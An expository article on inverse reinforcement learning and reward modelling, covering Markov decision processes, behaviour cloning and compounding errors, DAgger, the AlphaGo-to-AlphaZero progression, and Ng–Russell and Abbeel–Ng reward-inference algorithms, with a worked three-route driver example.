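# Inverse reinforcement learning and reward models: obtaining a reward when none is given

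## Tasks that come without a reward function

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves at a task by trial and error, guided by a numerical score called the reward. Somebody has to supply that reward. This is easy for chess, but nobody has a satisfactory formula for driving considerately or giving a helpful answer to a question. Inverse reinforcement learning takes records of people doing the task and infers a reward that would explain what they did. Reward modelling is the broader practice of learning a reward from any kind of human evidence, including judgements about which of two results is better. A system can then train on the learned reward much as it would have trained on one written by hand.

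Economists arrived independently at the same problem and at nearly the same mathematics. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys both literatures. Econometricians infer people's preferences from their choices to forecast how they would respond to an untried government policy, while machine-learning researchers mostly infer them to train a machine.

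### The decision process, with and without its reward

Both fields describe a task as a Markov decision process. It has a set of states (the situations that can arise) and a set of actions. A transition rule $p(s'|s,a)$ gives the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. A reward function $r(s,a)$ assigns a number to each action in each state, and a discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count relative to earlier ones. "Markov" means that the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state and action.

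A policy $\pi$ is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. Following a policy from some starting state produces a stream of rewards, and their discounted sum is the return. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 that arrives three steps from now adds $0.9^3 = 0.729$ to the return. Since both the policy and the world may involve chance, the return varies from run to run, and the value of a state is its average:

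$$V^\pi(s) = E_\pi\big[r(s,a_0) + \gamma\,r(s_1,a_1) + \gamma^2\,r(s_2,a_2) + \cdots\big],$$

where $a_0$ is the first action, and $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action $t$ steps later.

The value of an action, usually written $Q^\pi(s,a)$, is the same average for someone who takes action $a$ first and then follows the policy. Solving the process means finding a policy whose value is as high as possible from every state. Such a policy can take the action with the highest value in each state, so it never needs to choose at random. Rawat and Rust point out that this is awkward for anyone who studies real people, whose choices look random to an observer.

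*A survey of inverse reinforcement learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2021) denotes a decision process with its reward function removed by adding "\R", meaning "without R", to the symbol for the original process. One can still say which states exist and what each action does, and simulate any policy, but there is no basis for calling one policy better than another. Instead of a reward function, the learner gets a set of demonstrations, which are sequences of states and actions recorded while a person or other expert did the task. The formal problem is to find the reward function that best explains these demonstrations.

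### Why the reward is hard to write

Gleave and Toyer (2022) observe that the most direct way to automate a task is to specify the policy step by step, but that it is often easier to state the objective as a reward function and use reinforcement learning to find the steps. For some tasks, however, the objective is also hard to state.

Driving is the usual example, because everyone knows roughly what good driving involves. Abbeel and Ng (2011), in the Encyclopedia of Machine Learning's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, list speed, following distance, lane preference, frequency of lane changes and distance from the kerb. These factors are easy to list, but a reward function also has to specify how to weigh them against each other. Alexander (2018), in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, asks the reader to imagine deciding exactly how much more pedestrians matter than stop signs. Drivers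 make such trade-offs without being able to state them. Engineers who must state them often put a lot of effort into adjusting the numbers until the best policy under the reward is the one they had in mind.

Arora and Doshi describe a car merging onto a congested motorway. A designer might give +1 for any action near the junction that brings the car's speed closer to that of the car ahead, and −1 for any action that widens the gap in speed. A merging car does have to match the traffic, but this rule would not penalise a car that matched speed perfectly and squeezed in a metre in front of the vehicle behind. So the designer adds a term for the distance behind, then one for the distance ahead, and must weight each new term against all the others. Some omissions reward behaviour that defeats the purpose of the task. In a well-known textbook example, a vacuum robot earns reward for every bit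 of dirt it cleans up, and its best policy is to dump the dirt out and clean it up again, over and over.

Hand-written rewards are still useful, and Arora and Doshi grant that a rough one is enough in many domains. In a task that never ends, multiplying the reward by a positive constant, or adding a constant to it in every state, leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. Writing a reward by hand is difficult when a task requires a delicate balance between several conflicting considerations.

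Robot manipulation adds a problem of perception. Rawat and Rust take the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg from earlier work on learning from human preferences. A robot has camera images and joint angles, but no sensor that measures whether an egg is scrambled. Rewards for conversation are even harder to define. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) gives helpfulness, harmlessness and summary quality as examples for language models, and it is hard to see what inputs a formula for any of them would take.

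Games don't have these problems. In chess, a win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0, and a program can determine the result without asking anyone. Software can also run unit tests on code, and a proof checker can check a formal proof line by line. A reward from this kind of check is called a verifiable reward. Sun and van der Schaar treat mathematics and coding as the exceptions among language-model tasks, most of which have no such check.

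The border between tasks that come with a reward and tasks that don't is slightly blurred. According to the same paper, even in mathematics no oracle declares an answer correct, so the reward still has to come from data. That seems right for a checker that compares a final answer with a stored one, since somebody had to supply the stored answer, but less right for a formal proof. A verifiable reward can also be hard to earn. Winning at Go is a clear objective, but it is very hard to reach through random play, which is why AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, started from human games. Those games helped the program find wins but were not needed to define a win.

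### Russell's problem

In 1998, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, posed the inverse problem of determining which reward function an agent (whoever or whatever is acting) is optimising. The observer has records of the agent's behaviour over time in varied circumstances, records of what its senses take in, and a model of the physical world that includes the agent's body. A reinforcement learning algorithm maps a reward function to behaviour, and *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike et al., 2018) describes inverse reinforcement learning as the reverse of this mapping.

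Two years later, *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) presented the first algorithms and gave two reasons for wanting them. One was scientific, to find out what reward a natural system, such as a person or a foraging bee, is optimising. The other was apprenticeship, learning a skill from someone who already has it.

The second reason needs an argument, because an apprentice could copy the expert's actions instead. Ng and Russell, whom Alexander quotes, answer that the reward function is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". Arora and Doshi trace the point about transfer to Russell's original paper. A policy specifies an action for each state under one set of transition rules, and a slight change in those rules can make it useless. For example, the steering and braking that work on dry roads can put a car in a ditch on ice,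 although the driver still wants to arrive soon and safely. The argument is sound for the driver's actual reward. Whether it also holds for the reward an algorithm infers depends on identifiability, meaning whether the data would determine the reward function up to harmless changes.

Russell's formulation also assumes that the agent is optimising something, and doing it fairly well. Ng and Russell identified suboptimal behaviour as an important problem for later work. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, including Russell, 2026) still describes near-optimality as a standard assumption of the field, and a big limitation where the person is learning how to act.

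Leike and colleagues also object that the method assumes the person is pursuing the reward directly, even when that is a poor way to communicate it. Someone who wants coffee at eight every morning could say so in one sentence, but under this method would have to make coffee at eight for several days while the machine watched. People can also recognise success in tasks they can't do themselves. Hardly anyone could work out the joint movements that make a simulated figure run, though anyone can see whether it is running properly. For such tasks, it is easier to get a comparison, which is a judgement that one of two outcomes or stretches of behaviour is better than the other, than a demonstration. Both comparisons and demonstrations can be used to train a reward model, a learned function, usually a neural network, that stands in for the missing reward function.

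### Predicting, copying, and finding what to optimise

People who infer rewards are after different things, and the differences start to matter as soon as the observed person makes a mistake.

Some researchers infer rewards in order to predict future behaviour, possibly in a different environment, a motivation described in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021). Rawat and Rust give the example of Danish car tax, which has long been among the highest in the world and has varied little. Past data could not show directly what a cut would do, so economists estimated what Danish car owners care about and computed how they would behave under other tax rates. They found that lowering the tax on new cars and raising the tax on petrol could leave most citizens better off, raise revenue and cut carbon dioxide emissions. A good forecast has to include people's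 errors, because people will keep making them.

Others want a machine that does what the expert does. The straightforward method is behaviour cloning, which uses supervised learning to train a policy to predict the expert's action in each recorded state, without any reward. ALVINN, a self-driving system of the late 1980s, learned to imitate human driving this way. Cloned policies can fail in situations their data doesn't cover. Another method is to infer a reward and use it to train the policy. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) proved that their algorithm performs close to the expert's level, as measured by the expert's own unknown reward, even though it may never recover that reward.

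The third aim is to find out what is worth optimising and then optimise it, perhaps better than the person did. Arora and Doshi describe work in which researchers inferred an expert pilot's preferences over 24 features of helicopter flight from recorded data, then used reinforcement learning with the inferred reward to teach a real remote-controlled helicopter advanced manoeuvres. This aim requires the inferred reward to be accurate over the widest range of behaviour. Forecasting or copying people mainly requires it to be right about things they do, but an optimiser will also search through behaviour that nobody has demonstrated.

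### Text generation as a decision process

A language model writes by choosing one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. Sun and van der Schaar show that this fits the definitions above with little adjustment. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the language model. The starting states are users' prompts. If the text so far is "The color of the sky" and the model picks "is", the next state is "The color of the sky is". The process stops when the model picks an end token or reaches a length limit.

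Within a single response, the transition rule is deterministic and fully known, because it only appends the chosen token. In driving, the next state also depends on other cars, whose movements the driver can't predict with certainty. Over a whole conversation, the transition includes the user's replies, which nobody knows in advance.

The discount factor $\gamma$ determines how strongly shorter correct answers are preferred. If a correct answer receives a single reward of 1 at the end, then at $\gamma = 1$ an answer of 300,000 tokens is as good as one of 300. At $\gamma = 0.999$, the short answer is worth about 0.74 and the long one practically nothing.

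So four parts of the process are known, but the reward is missing. A table could not store a reward for every text, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{50}$ different texts just ten tokens long. Whatever replaces the reward has to generalise from the few texts that people have judged to the many they have not, which is the practical reason why a reward model for text is a neural network.

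### A driver and three routes

A much smaller example, with an invented driver and invented numbers, can be worked out by hand. Every morning the driver leaves from the same place and takes one of three routes to the same destination. This decision process has one starting state and three actions, and it ends after one action, so the discount factor has no effect. Her reward is −0.5 for each minute and −1.5 for each muddy stretch of road, and nothing else affects it.

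| Route | Minutes | Muddy stretches | Hidden reward | Trips out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | −5.0 | 507 |
| B | 8 | 1 | −5.5 | 307 |
| C | 6 | 2 | −6.0 | 186 |

Route A is the best for her, yet she takes it only about half the time. The example makes her noisily rational, which means that she chooses better options more often, with probability proportional to the exponential of their reward:

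$$P(\text{route } i) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}+e^{r_C}}.$$

For A, B and C this gives probabilities of about 0.506, 0.307 and 0.186, and the table shows the corresponding counts, rounded to add up to 1,000. Econometricians use the same formula but assume, as Rawat and Rust explain, that the driver always makes the best choice using information the observer lacks, such as which road has a tractor on it that morning. Under that assumption, her trips on B and C are the best choices on those days, whereas this example treats them as mistakes. The difference would matter a good deal to someone who wanted to advise the driver, but the counts can't be used to tell which explanation is true.

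An observer sees the minutes, the muddy stretches and the trips. The two weights are hidden, so the observer doesn't know that she would accept three extra minutes to avoid one muddy stretch. Barnes and colleagues (2023) tackled the same kind of problem at a much larger scale in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*. They inferred travellers' route preferences from real journeys and report a 16–24% improvement in route quality worldwide. Rawat and Rust put the scale at 110 million trips and 360 million parameters, and as of August 2026 they knew of no larger published application.

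The three aims give different results for the invented driver. An accurate forecaster would expect her to take A on about 507 of her next 1,000 trips. A system that copied her faithfully would take A just as often, mistakes included. A system that optimised her hidden reward would take A every morning.

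## Copying an expert, and what the Go programs showed about its limits

Inferring a reward is worthwhile only where copying the expert falls short. Behaviour cloning, which copies the expert directly, is simpler because it needs no reward, simulator or trial and error. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) write in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that imitation often needs less data than reinforcement learning and trains more stably, which helps explain its wide use in self-driving cars and robotics. It can also learn skills that nobody could write as a formula, such as how firmly to grasp a wet cup, an example from the robotics survey *Physical AI* (2026).

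The method starts from $n$ demonstrations of $H$ steps each, where $H$, the horizon, is the number of actions in one run of the task. It looks for the policy that makes the recorded actions as probable as possible:

$$\hat\pi = \arg\min_{\pi} \sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{h=1}^{H} \log\frac{1}{\pi(a_h^i \mid s_h^i)}.$$

This is the log loss. A recorded action adds 0.01 to the sum if the policy gave it probability 0.99, and 4.6 if the policy gave it probability 0.01. Language models learn to predict the next token by minimising the same loss.

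A clone can do worse than the expert because small errors take it into situations that the demonstrations don't cover. Demonstrations from those situations can repair the errors. Even a clone that matches the expert perfectly won't be good enough if the expert isn't, and more demonstrations from the same expert won't fix that.

### How small errors add up

The clone is trained on states from the expert's behaviour, but once it is in control, its own actions determine which states it encounters. This is a case of distribution shift, a difference between the situations in the training data and those the trained policy encounters.

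Suppose that every step earns a reward between 0 and 1, and that the clone picks a wrong action with probability $\varepsilon$ in the states the expert visits. Until its first mistake, the clone is in states the expert would also have reached, so the chance that it has made a mistake by step $t$ is at most $\varepsilon t$. After the mistake it may be somewhere the demonstrations never went, and in the worst case it earns nothing from then on. The expected loss at step $t$ is therefore at most $\varepsilon t$, and over the whole run it is at most

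$$\varepsilon(1+2+\dots+H) = \frac{\varepsilon H(H+1)}{2},$$

which grows like $\varepsilon H^2$. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the bound as $\varepsilon H^2$, which also covers error rates that vary from step to step, and point out that the loss really does grow this way in some tasks.

A walk along a cliff edge is one example. If the clone slips with probability 0.001 at each step and can't climb back, it loses an average of 4.9 steps' worth of reward on a 100-step path and 18.8 on a 200-step path, almost four times as much. If each slip lost the clone only that step's reward, the average losses would be 0.1 and 0.2.

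### Letting the learner drive

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). The expert first does the task, and the learner trains on the recording. Then the learned policy takes control, and the expert labels each state it reaches with the action the expert would have taken. The learner retrains on the old and new data together, and the cycle repeats. If the learned policy tends to drift towards the kerb, the dataset soon contains many examples of steering away from it.

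To see why this can reduce the cost, imagine handing control from the expert to the learner one step at a time. At one extreme, the expert acts throughout. Next, the learner takes the first action and the expert takes the rest, then the learner takes the first two, and so on until the learner does everything. Each handover changes a single action, in a state the learner itself has reached, and it makes a difference only if the learner disagrees with the expert there. Let $\varepsilon$ now be the average chance of that, and let $u$ be the most that one wrong action can cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Adding up the $H$ handovers gives

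$$J(\text{expert}) - J(\text{learner}) \le u\,\varepsilon H,$$

where $J$ is the expected total reward. If the expert can recover from any single mistake within a few steps, $u$ is a small constant and the loss grows only in proportion to $H$. On the cliff edge even the expert can't recover, so $u$ is about as large as $H$ and the quadratic cost returns. The two versions of $\varepsilon$ also differ. DAgger's error rate applies to the states the learner reaches, which may be harder to get right than the expert's.

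DAgger worked well on Super Tux Kart, a racing game in which a kart can fall off a track that floats in space. Ross and colleagues trained a simple controller to steer from the screen image, with a human as the expert. Under behaviour cloning, extra laps from the human didn't reduce the number of falls, because the laps were nearly all alike and didn't show how to recover. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds of about 1,000 labelled images each. In Super Mario Bros., the cloned player often got stuck against obstacles. The expert, a planning program, always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so the data had no examples of what to do right next to one. DAgger produced those examples because its learner got stuck during training.

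An expert has to supply all these labels, and Foster and colleagues note that access to the expert can be costly or impossible. Where an expert is available, DAgger is still a standard remedy for compounding errors in robotics, according to *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026).

### How serious the compounding is

For a long time the quadratic bound was the usual argument for interactive methods. Foster and colleagues showed that it is too pessimistic about a common case. Their result concerns how fast the error falls as demonstrations accumulate, and they don't dispute that an error of $\varepsilon$ can grow to $\varepsilon H^2$.

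They count whole runs instead of single steps. Let $\rho$ be the probability that the clone and a deterministic expert disagree at least once in a run. A run without disagreement loses nothing, and any other run loses at most $R$, the largest total reward available, so the expected loss is at most $R\rho$. It doesn't matter whether the expert or the clone is in control when $\rho$ is measured, because their runs are identical up to the first disagreement. This is how the argument gets around distribution shift. Training with the log loss then pushes $\rho$ down in proportion to $1/n$, with no factor of $H$. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

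$$J(\text{expert}) - J(\text{clone}) \le \frac{8R\,\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n},$$

where $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the learner can choose from. If the task pays a single reward of 1 at the end, the horizon drops out entirely. If it pays up to 1 at every step, $R$ equals $H$ and the loss grows in proportion to $H$, which previously seemed to require an interactive method.

The result requires a learner that can represent the expert's policy. The learner must also use the same parameters at every step, because otherwise $\log|\Pi|$ grows with $H$. If the expert acts partly at random and rewards arrive at every step, the number of demonstrations needed can grow as $H^2$ again, even for methods that query the expert. When Foster and colleagues cloned neural-network experts for a simulated walker and an Atari game, longer horizons didn't hurt performance. Longer horizons did hurt on a task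 of closing brackets in the right order, which they attribute to longer strings requiring a more complicated expert. In all these tests the clone had the same architecture as its expert, so it could in principle match the expert exactly.

A robot copying a person has no such guarantee. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) tested imitation in tasks where the learner sees only part of the state, with horizons from 50 to 450 steps. The cloned policies' losses depended strongly on the horizon, and DAgger's less so. The paper suggests that the learner's inability to represent the expert is a more basic cause than a shortage of data. In *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) studied what interaction with the expert adds in this situation. They found that a learner that can query the expert only needs to be able to represent how good each action is if the expert's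 policy is followed afterwards, not the policy itself, which may be far more complicated. They also proved that this is not enough in general when the learner has only fixed recordings. In their experiments, their method's gain over cloning and DAgger was largest when the learner's network was much smaller than the expert's.

Continuous actions, such as steering angles, can make errors grow much faster. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that errors can grow exponentially with the horizon, even in a physical system that is stable by itself, although demonstrations with good coverage avoid this. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) argues that the reassuring results for discrete actions don't carry over, because they rely on a closeness to the expert that isn't feasible with continuous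 actions. But the simulated walker's clones didn't deteriorate even though its actions are continuous, so exponential growth is a worst case.

### The demonstrator's ceiling

All these bounds measure the distance to the expert. A learner with zero error is exactly as good as the expert, and Foster and colleagues explicitly don't assume that the expert is optimal. A perfect clone of the invented driver with three routes keeps her mix of routes and gets an average reward of −5.34, while always taking A would give −5.0. The difference is equivalent to about 40 seconds of driving every morning, and another million recorded trips wouldn't reduce it.

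A system trained by copying can sometimes do better than the driver it learned from by always taking the route with the highest cloned probability, which is A. This works when mistakes are scattered and the right action is the most frequent one. It also assumes that B and C are mistakes, not sensible responses to a tractor on the road.

*Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies the same idea over many steps. The expert follows a good policy but with probability $\eta$ does something else, and the learner has to match the good policy underneath. With fixed recordings, the number of demonstrations required grows exponentially with the horizon $H$ once $\eta$ exceeds roughly $1/H$, because long demonstrations are rarely free of errors. If each of 31 steps goes wrong with probability 0.2, only about one demonstration in a thousand has no errors. If the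 learner can ask the noisy expert what to do in the states the learner itself reaches, the number of rounds it needs grows only polynomially. The main versions of these results assume that the learner knows how the noise works. Sriraman and colleagues admit this is unrealistic, but they extend the results to unknown noise when the underlying expert is deterministic.

Removing noise can't correct an error the expert makes consistently. If the driver wrongly believed that route A was closed, she would never take it, and nothing in her trips would suggest that it was the best. To discover that, a learner needs a way to judge routes other than by how often she takes them. People's rankings of better and worse demonstrations can provide one. The rules of Go also provide a way to judge play, which is why DeepMind's Go programs became the favourite example of machines surpassing their human teachers.

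### From AlphaGo to AlphaZero

The first AlphaGo, which beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015, went well beyond imitation. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* describes its stages. A policy network learned to predict expert human moves, which is behaviour cloning. Reinforcement learning then improved this network, and a value network learned to predict the winner of games that the improved network played against itself. During a match, a tree search used the policy network to focus on promising moves, and judged the resulting positions with the value network and quick simulated games called rollouts. The version that beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016 was similar, but had larger networks and a value network trained on stronger self-play games.

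AlphaGo Zero, from 2017, started with random play and used no human games. Its single network takes a board position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. Before each move, the program runs 1,600 simulations from the current position. Each simulation follows moves that have scored well so far, with a bonus for moves that have a high probability from the network but have rarely been tried in the search. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the program averages that evaluation into the score of every move that led there. The moves tried most often in the simulations are usually much better than the move the network rates most probable.

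The program then trains the network to agree with its search. The loss for one position is

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2,$$

where $z$ is 1 or −1 for the game's actual result, $v$ is the network's prediction of it, $p$ is the network's move probabilities, $\pi$ is the search's move probabilities, and the last term keeps the network's parameters $\theta$ small. The middle term is the log loss of behaviour cloning. So AlphaGo Zero imitates a teacher too, but its teacher is the network plus search, and it improves whenever the network does. It also has something in common with DAgger, because the search labels positions from the program's own games. The game result $z$ is what ties all this to winning. Without it, the network and its search could agree with each other on bad moves.

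Silver and colleagues compared the programs in a tournament with five seconds per move. On the rating scale they used, a lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games.

| Program | Start of training | Rating | Notable result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | Human games | 3,144 | Beat Fan Hui, 2015 |
| AlphaGo Lee | Human games | 3,739 | Beat Lee Sedol 4–1, 2016 |
| AlphaGo Master | Human games | 4,858 | Beat top professionals 60–0 online, 2017 |
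| AlphaGo Zero | Random play | 5,185 | Beat AlphaGo Master 89–11 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | Random play | 3,055 | |

The AlphaGo Zero in the table trained for 40 days on 29 million games against itself. A smaller version overtook AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours and beat it 100–0 after 72 hours, under the conditions of the Lee Sedol match. AlphaZero then extended the approach to chess and shogi as well as Go. It used 5,000 of Google's specialised processors to generate games and another 64 to train the networks, according to Liu and Wang (2026), in *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay*.

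The 100–0 score is a poor measure of the harm done by human data, because the two programs also had different networks. When Silver and colleagues trained several designs on the same set of games, AlphaGo Zero's newer type of layer added over 600 rating points, and merging the policy and value networks added about another 600. AlphaGo Master is a closer comparison. It used the same architecture and learning algorithm as AlphaGo Zero but started from human games, and it also kept the hand-designed inputs and rollouts of the earlier programs. It lost clearly, but nobody can tell from the match how much of the gap was due to starting from human games.

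### One network, two teachers

Silver and colleagues ran a more controlled test of human data. They trained a network with the same design as the three-day AlphaGo Zero, with 20 residual blocks (groups of layers with a shortcut around them), for three days on games from KGS, an online Go server. They used the loss above, but replaced the search's probabilities with the human's move and put much less weight on predicting the winner to prevent overfitting. They then paired this network with a similar search and played it against the self-taught program.

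| Network | Human moves predicted, KGS test games | Human moves predicted, professional games | Error in predicting the winner, professional games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on human games | 60.4% | 54.3% | 0.207 |
| Self-taught, 20 blocks, 3 days | – | 49.0% | 0.177 |
| Self-taught, 40 blocks, 40 days | – | 51.3% | 0.180 |

The human-trained network's 60.4% was better than any previously published result. The player using it was stronger at first, but the self-taught player defeated it within the first 24 hours of training. The paper plots the human-trained player's rating but doesn't give the number. The paper is also inconsistent about which network better predicted the winners of professional games. The text says it was the human-trained network, but the table of errors, reproduced in the last column, shows that the self-taught ones did better.

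So the network that was better at predicting people's moves was worse at Go. This is good evidence that a more accurate imitator can be less skilled at the task, and that a self-taught player can surpass one that copies humans. It doesn't fully isolate the cause, though. The paper's table describes the KGS games as amateur, so the network was limited partly by the skill of amateurs, and one trained only on top professionals might have become stronger. The self-taught program also generated 4.9 million games in three days and could always make more, while the human collection was fixed. The human-trained player also did more than imitate. It had learned from who won the human games, and it used the exact rules of Go to search ahead.

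### What Go supplied

The step from AlphaGo to AlphaGo Zero is evidence that, in a game with a known reward, a program can become much better than any human without human examples. People sometimes draw the broader conclusion that imitation is a dead end and that learning from a reward is better, but most of the tasks that motivate reward inference have no known reward to learn from.

AlphaGo Zero had the true reward, because the rules determine who has won. It also had a perfect model of the game, so its search could work out what position any sequence of moves would lead to. Self-play gave it an opponent of its own strength at every stage. A random player would almost never beat a professional, but it wins about half its games against a copy of itself, so the reward carries information from the first game. A program learning to drive has no equivalent of these advantages, and can't adjust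 the difficulty of the road to its current ability.

The results also don't show that a reward inferred from human games would have worked as well as the real one. AlphaGo Zero came to favor corner sequences that no human was known to play. The real reward was as reliable for these as for familiar sequences, because the rules define winning the same way in every position. An inferred reward would have had to extrapolate from human games to positions unlike any in the data, and the search would have tended to select moves that this reward rated too highly.

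A small change in the reward is enough to produce a different player. Liu and Wang, who trained a Go program of their own, observed that earlier programs stop competing for every point near the end of a game that is already decided, as a human player would not. An algorithm that inferred a reward from human games would see people fighting for those points and could easily conclude that the margin matters. To encourage such play, Liu and Wang deliberately added a margin term to their reward:

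$$r = \operatorname{sign}(\text{score})\,\bigl(5 + 2\log_{10}(1+|\text{score}|)\bigr).$$

Under this formula, a win by half a point is worth 5.35 and a win by 50.5 points is worth 8.42. A program that maximised it would choose an 80% chance of winning by 50.5 points and a 20% chance of losing by half a point over a certain half-point win, because the gamble is worth 5.67 on average. Someone who only wanted to win would always take the certain win. The term may do little harm in practice, but its designers knew it was there, whereas people who infer a reward from data often don't know that it includes such a term.

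### Learning without search, and learning with a head start

AlphaGo Zero's network without search rates more than 2,000 points lower than the full program, so search may account for most of its strength. Liu and Wang's program, QZero, is a partial test of this. It learned from self-play without human games and without looking ahead during training. A single network predicts the eventual return from each move, and training adjusts those predictions using positions stored from past games. After five months on seven consumer graphics cards, QZero settled at the rank of 5 dan on an online platform, which Liu and Wang estimate as a rating of 2,000–2,100.

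The QZero paper describes its program as comparable to AlphaGo, but the comparison is with AlphaGo's network without search, which was rated about 2,200 Elo. AlphaGo Zero's network reached 3,055, and top professionals are rated around 3,600–3,800. QZero was still improving when it was tested. The result shows that self-play without search can take a program from random play to strong amateur level, as long as it has the true reward and can play an unlimited number of games. It doesn't show that a program can reach superhuman level without search.

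QZero also had trouble getting started. At first its predictions were based on other predictions that were still random, and in all three attempts the network's outputs collapsed to identical values. Training succeeded only after Liu and Wang added an initial phase in which the network learned directly from the final results of games. Demonstrations can also get a program through this early stage, but in Go they saved little time, since the player trained on human games kept its lead for less than a day.

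Demonstrations can matter far more where early success is rare. A robot that moves its arm at random may never complete a task with several stages, and it isn't automatically given easier versions of the task, as a system learning through self-play is. *Physical AI* describes work on robot manipulation in which policies trained on recorded human demonstrations solved tasks that the competing reinforcement-learning methods could not. Those policies relied on imitation alone, so the result doesn't show how much starting from demonstrations would have helped the reinforcement-learning methods. AlphaGo Master successfully combined the two approaches. It started from human games, continued with reinforcement learning on the true reward, and beat the best human players 60–0, which shows that a system can surpass its demonstrators if it has a good reward to train on afterwards.

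## Inferring a reward from demonstrations

The rules of Go supply a reward. When a task has no such rules, the reward has to come from an expert's demonstrations. The oldest method of inferring it looks for a reward that makes the expert's behaviour optimal, while most later methods only require the behaviour to be likely.

Many of these methods assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features, $r(s) = w\cdot\phi(s)$, where $\phi(s)$ lists measurable facts about a state and $w$ their weights. For the invented driver with three routes, the features are minutes and muddy stretches. Somebody still has to choose the features. Abbeel and Ng point out that a separate feature for every state and action could express any reward, but such a reward would not generalize to states missing from the demonstrations.

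### A reward that makes the expert optimal

Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* starts with the easiest case, in which the observer knows the transition rule and the expert's whole policy, and there are finitely many states. Suppose that the reward depends only on the state, and list the rewards in a vector $R$. If $P$ is the matrix of transition probabilities under the expert's policy, the expert's values satisfy $V = R + \gamma P V$, so $V = (I-\gamma P)^{-1}R$. The policy is optimal exactly when no other action leads to better states on average. For every action $a$, this means

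$$(P - P_a)(I-\gamma P)^{-1}R \ge 0,$$

where $P_a$ contains the transition probabilities for taking $a$ in every state.

A reward of zero everywhere passes this test, because it makes every policy optimal. Ng and Russell therefore choose the reward that gives the expert's actions the largest advantage over the next-best ones, summed over all states. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) list two additions. A cap on the size of the rewards stops the advantage from growing without limit, and a penalty on their total size favours rewards that are zero in most states. The resulting problem is a linear programme, which standard software can solve in a single run.

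Suppose an observer assumes that the driver's policy is to take route A. A is at least as good as B and C whenever twice the weight on minutes is at least the weight on muddy stretches. Her hidden weights, −0.5 and −1.5, satisfy this condition, but so do many others. If each weight must be between −2 and 2 and there is no penalty, A's advantage is largest with a weight of 2 on minutes and −2 on mud. The method also doesn't allow for mistakes, so it ignores the 493 trips on which she took B or C.

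Ng and Russell also gave a version of their method for cases where only recorded trajectories are available, which The Gradient describes as more common with human data. The Brown slides call the method an important first step but not very practical.

### Matching the expert's features

Abbeel and Ng gave up on finding the right weights and concentrated on performing as well as the expert. They add up the discounted features that a policy encounters:

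$$\mu(\pi) = E_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\phi(s_t)\right].$$

Since the reward is a weighted sum of features, a policy's value is $w\cdot\mu(\pi)$, where $\mu(\pi)$ denotes the policy's feature expectations. Two policies with nearly the same feature expectations therefore have nearly the same value, whatever the weights are. A learner that matches the expert's feature expectations does as well as the expert under the expert's reward, even if it doesn't know that reward.

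The algorithm works as follows:

1. Start with any policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights, as a vector of length at most 1, under which the expert beats the best policy found so far by the widest margin.
3. Stop if the margin is no more than a chosen tolerance $\varepsilon$.
4. Otherwise, use reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights, add it to the collection and go back to step 2.

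At the end, a person can pick an acceptable policy from the collection, or the program can choose one at random at the start of each run, with probabilities that bring the average features as close as possible to the expert's.

Abbeel and Ng proved that the loop ends after a limited number of rounds, and that $2k\log(2k/\delta)/(\varepsilon(1-\gamma))^2$ demonstrations are enough for $k$ features, a failure probability of $\delta$ and a tolerance of $\varepsilon$. With ten features, $\gamma = 0.9$, a 5% chance of failure and a tolerance of a tenth of the largest possible return, this is about 12,000 demonstrations. Far fewer were enough in their experiments. On a 128 by 128 grid where only a few regions had a reward, the learner performed nearly as well as the expert after a handful of demonstrations, while methods that copied actions needed many more. However, the expert in this test was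 optimal and the features were exactly the right ones.

In a driving simulator, one of the researchers demonstrated five driving styles for two minutes each, including one that aimed to hit as many cars as possible. The learned policies roughly reproduced every style. When the style was to stay in the middle lane and ignore other cars, the algorithm gave collisions a small positive weight, although the driver was supposed to be indifferent to them.

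Matching features also doesn't determine a unique policy. A learner that takes route A on 66% of mornings and C on the other 34% averages 8.64 minutes and 0.68 muddy stretches, like the driver, and earns the same average reward. But it never takes B, which she takes on almost a third of her trips, so it would predict her behaviour poorly.

### The maximum-entropy model and its gradient

Many distributions over routes match the driver's average feature values. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose the one with the highest entropy, $-\sum P\log P$, which measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. This adds no preference among routes beyond what matching the features requires.

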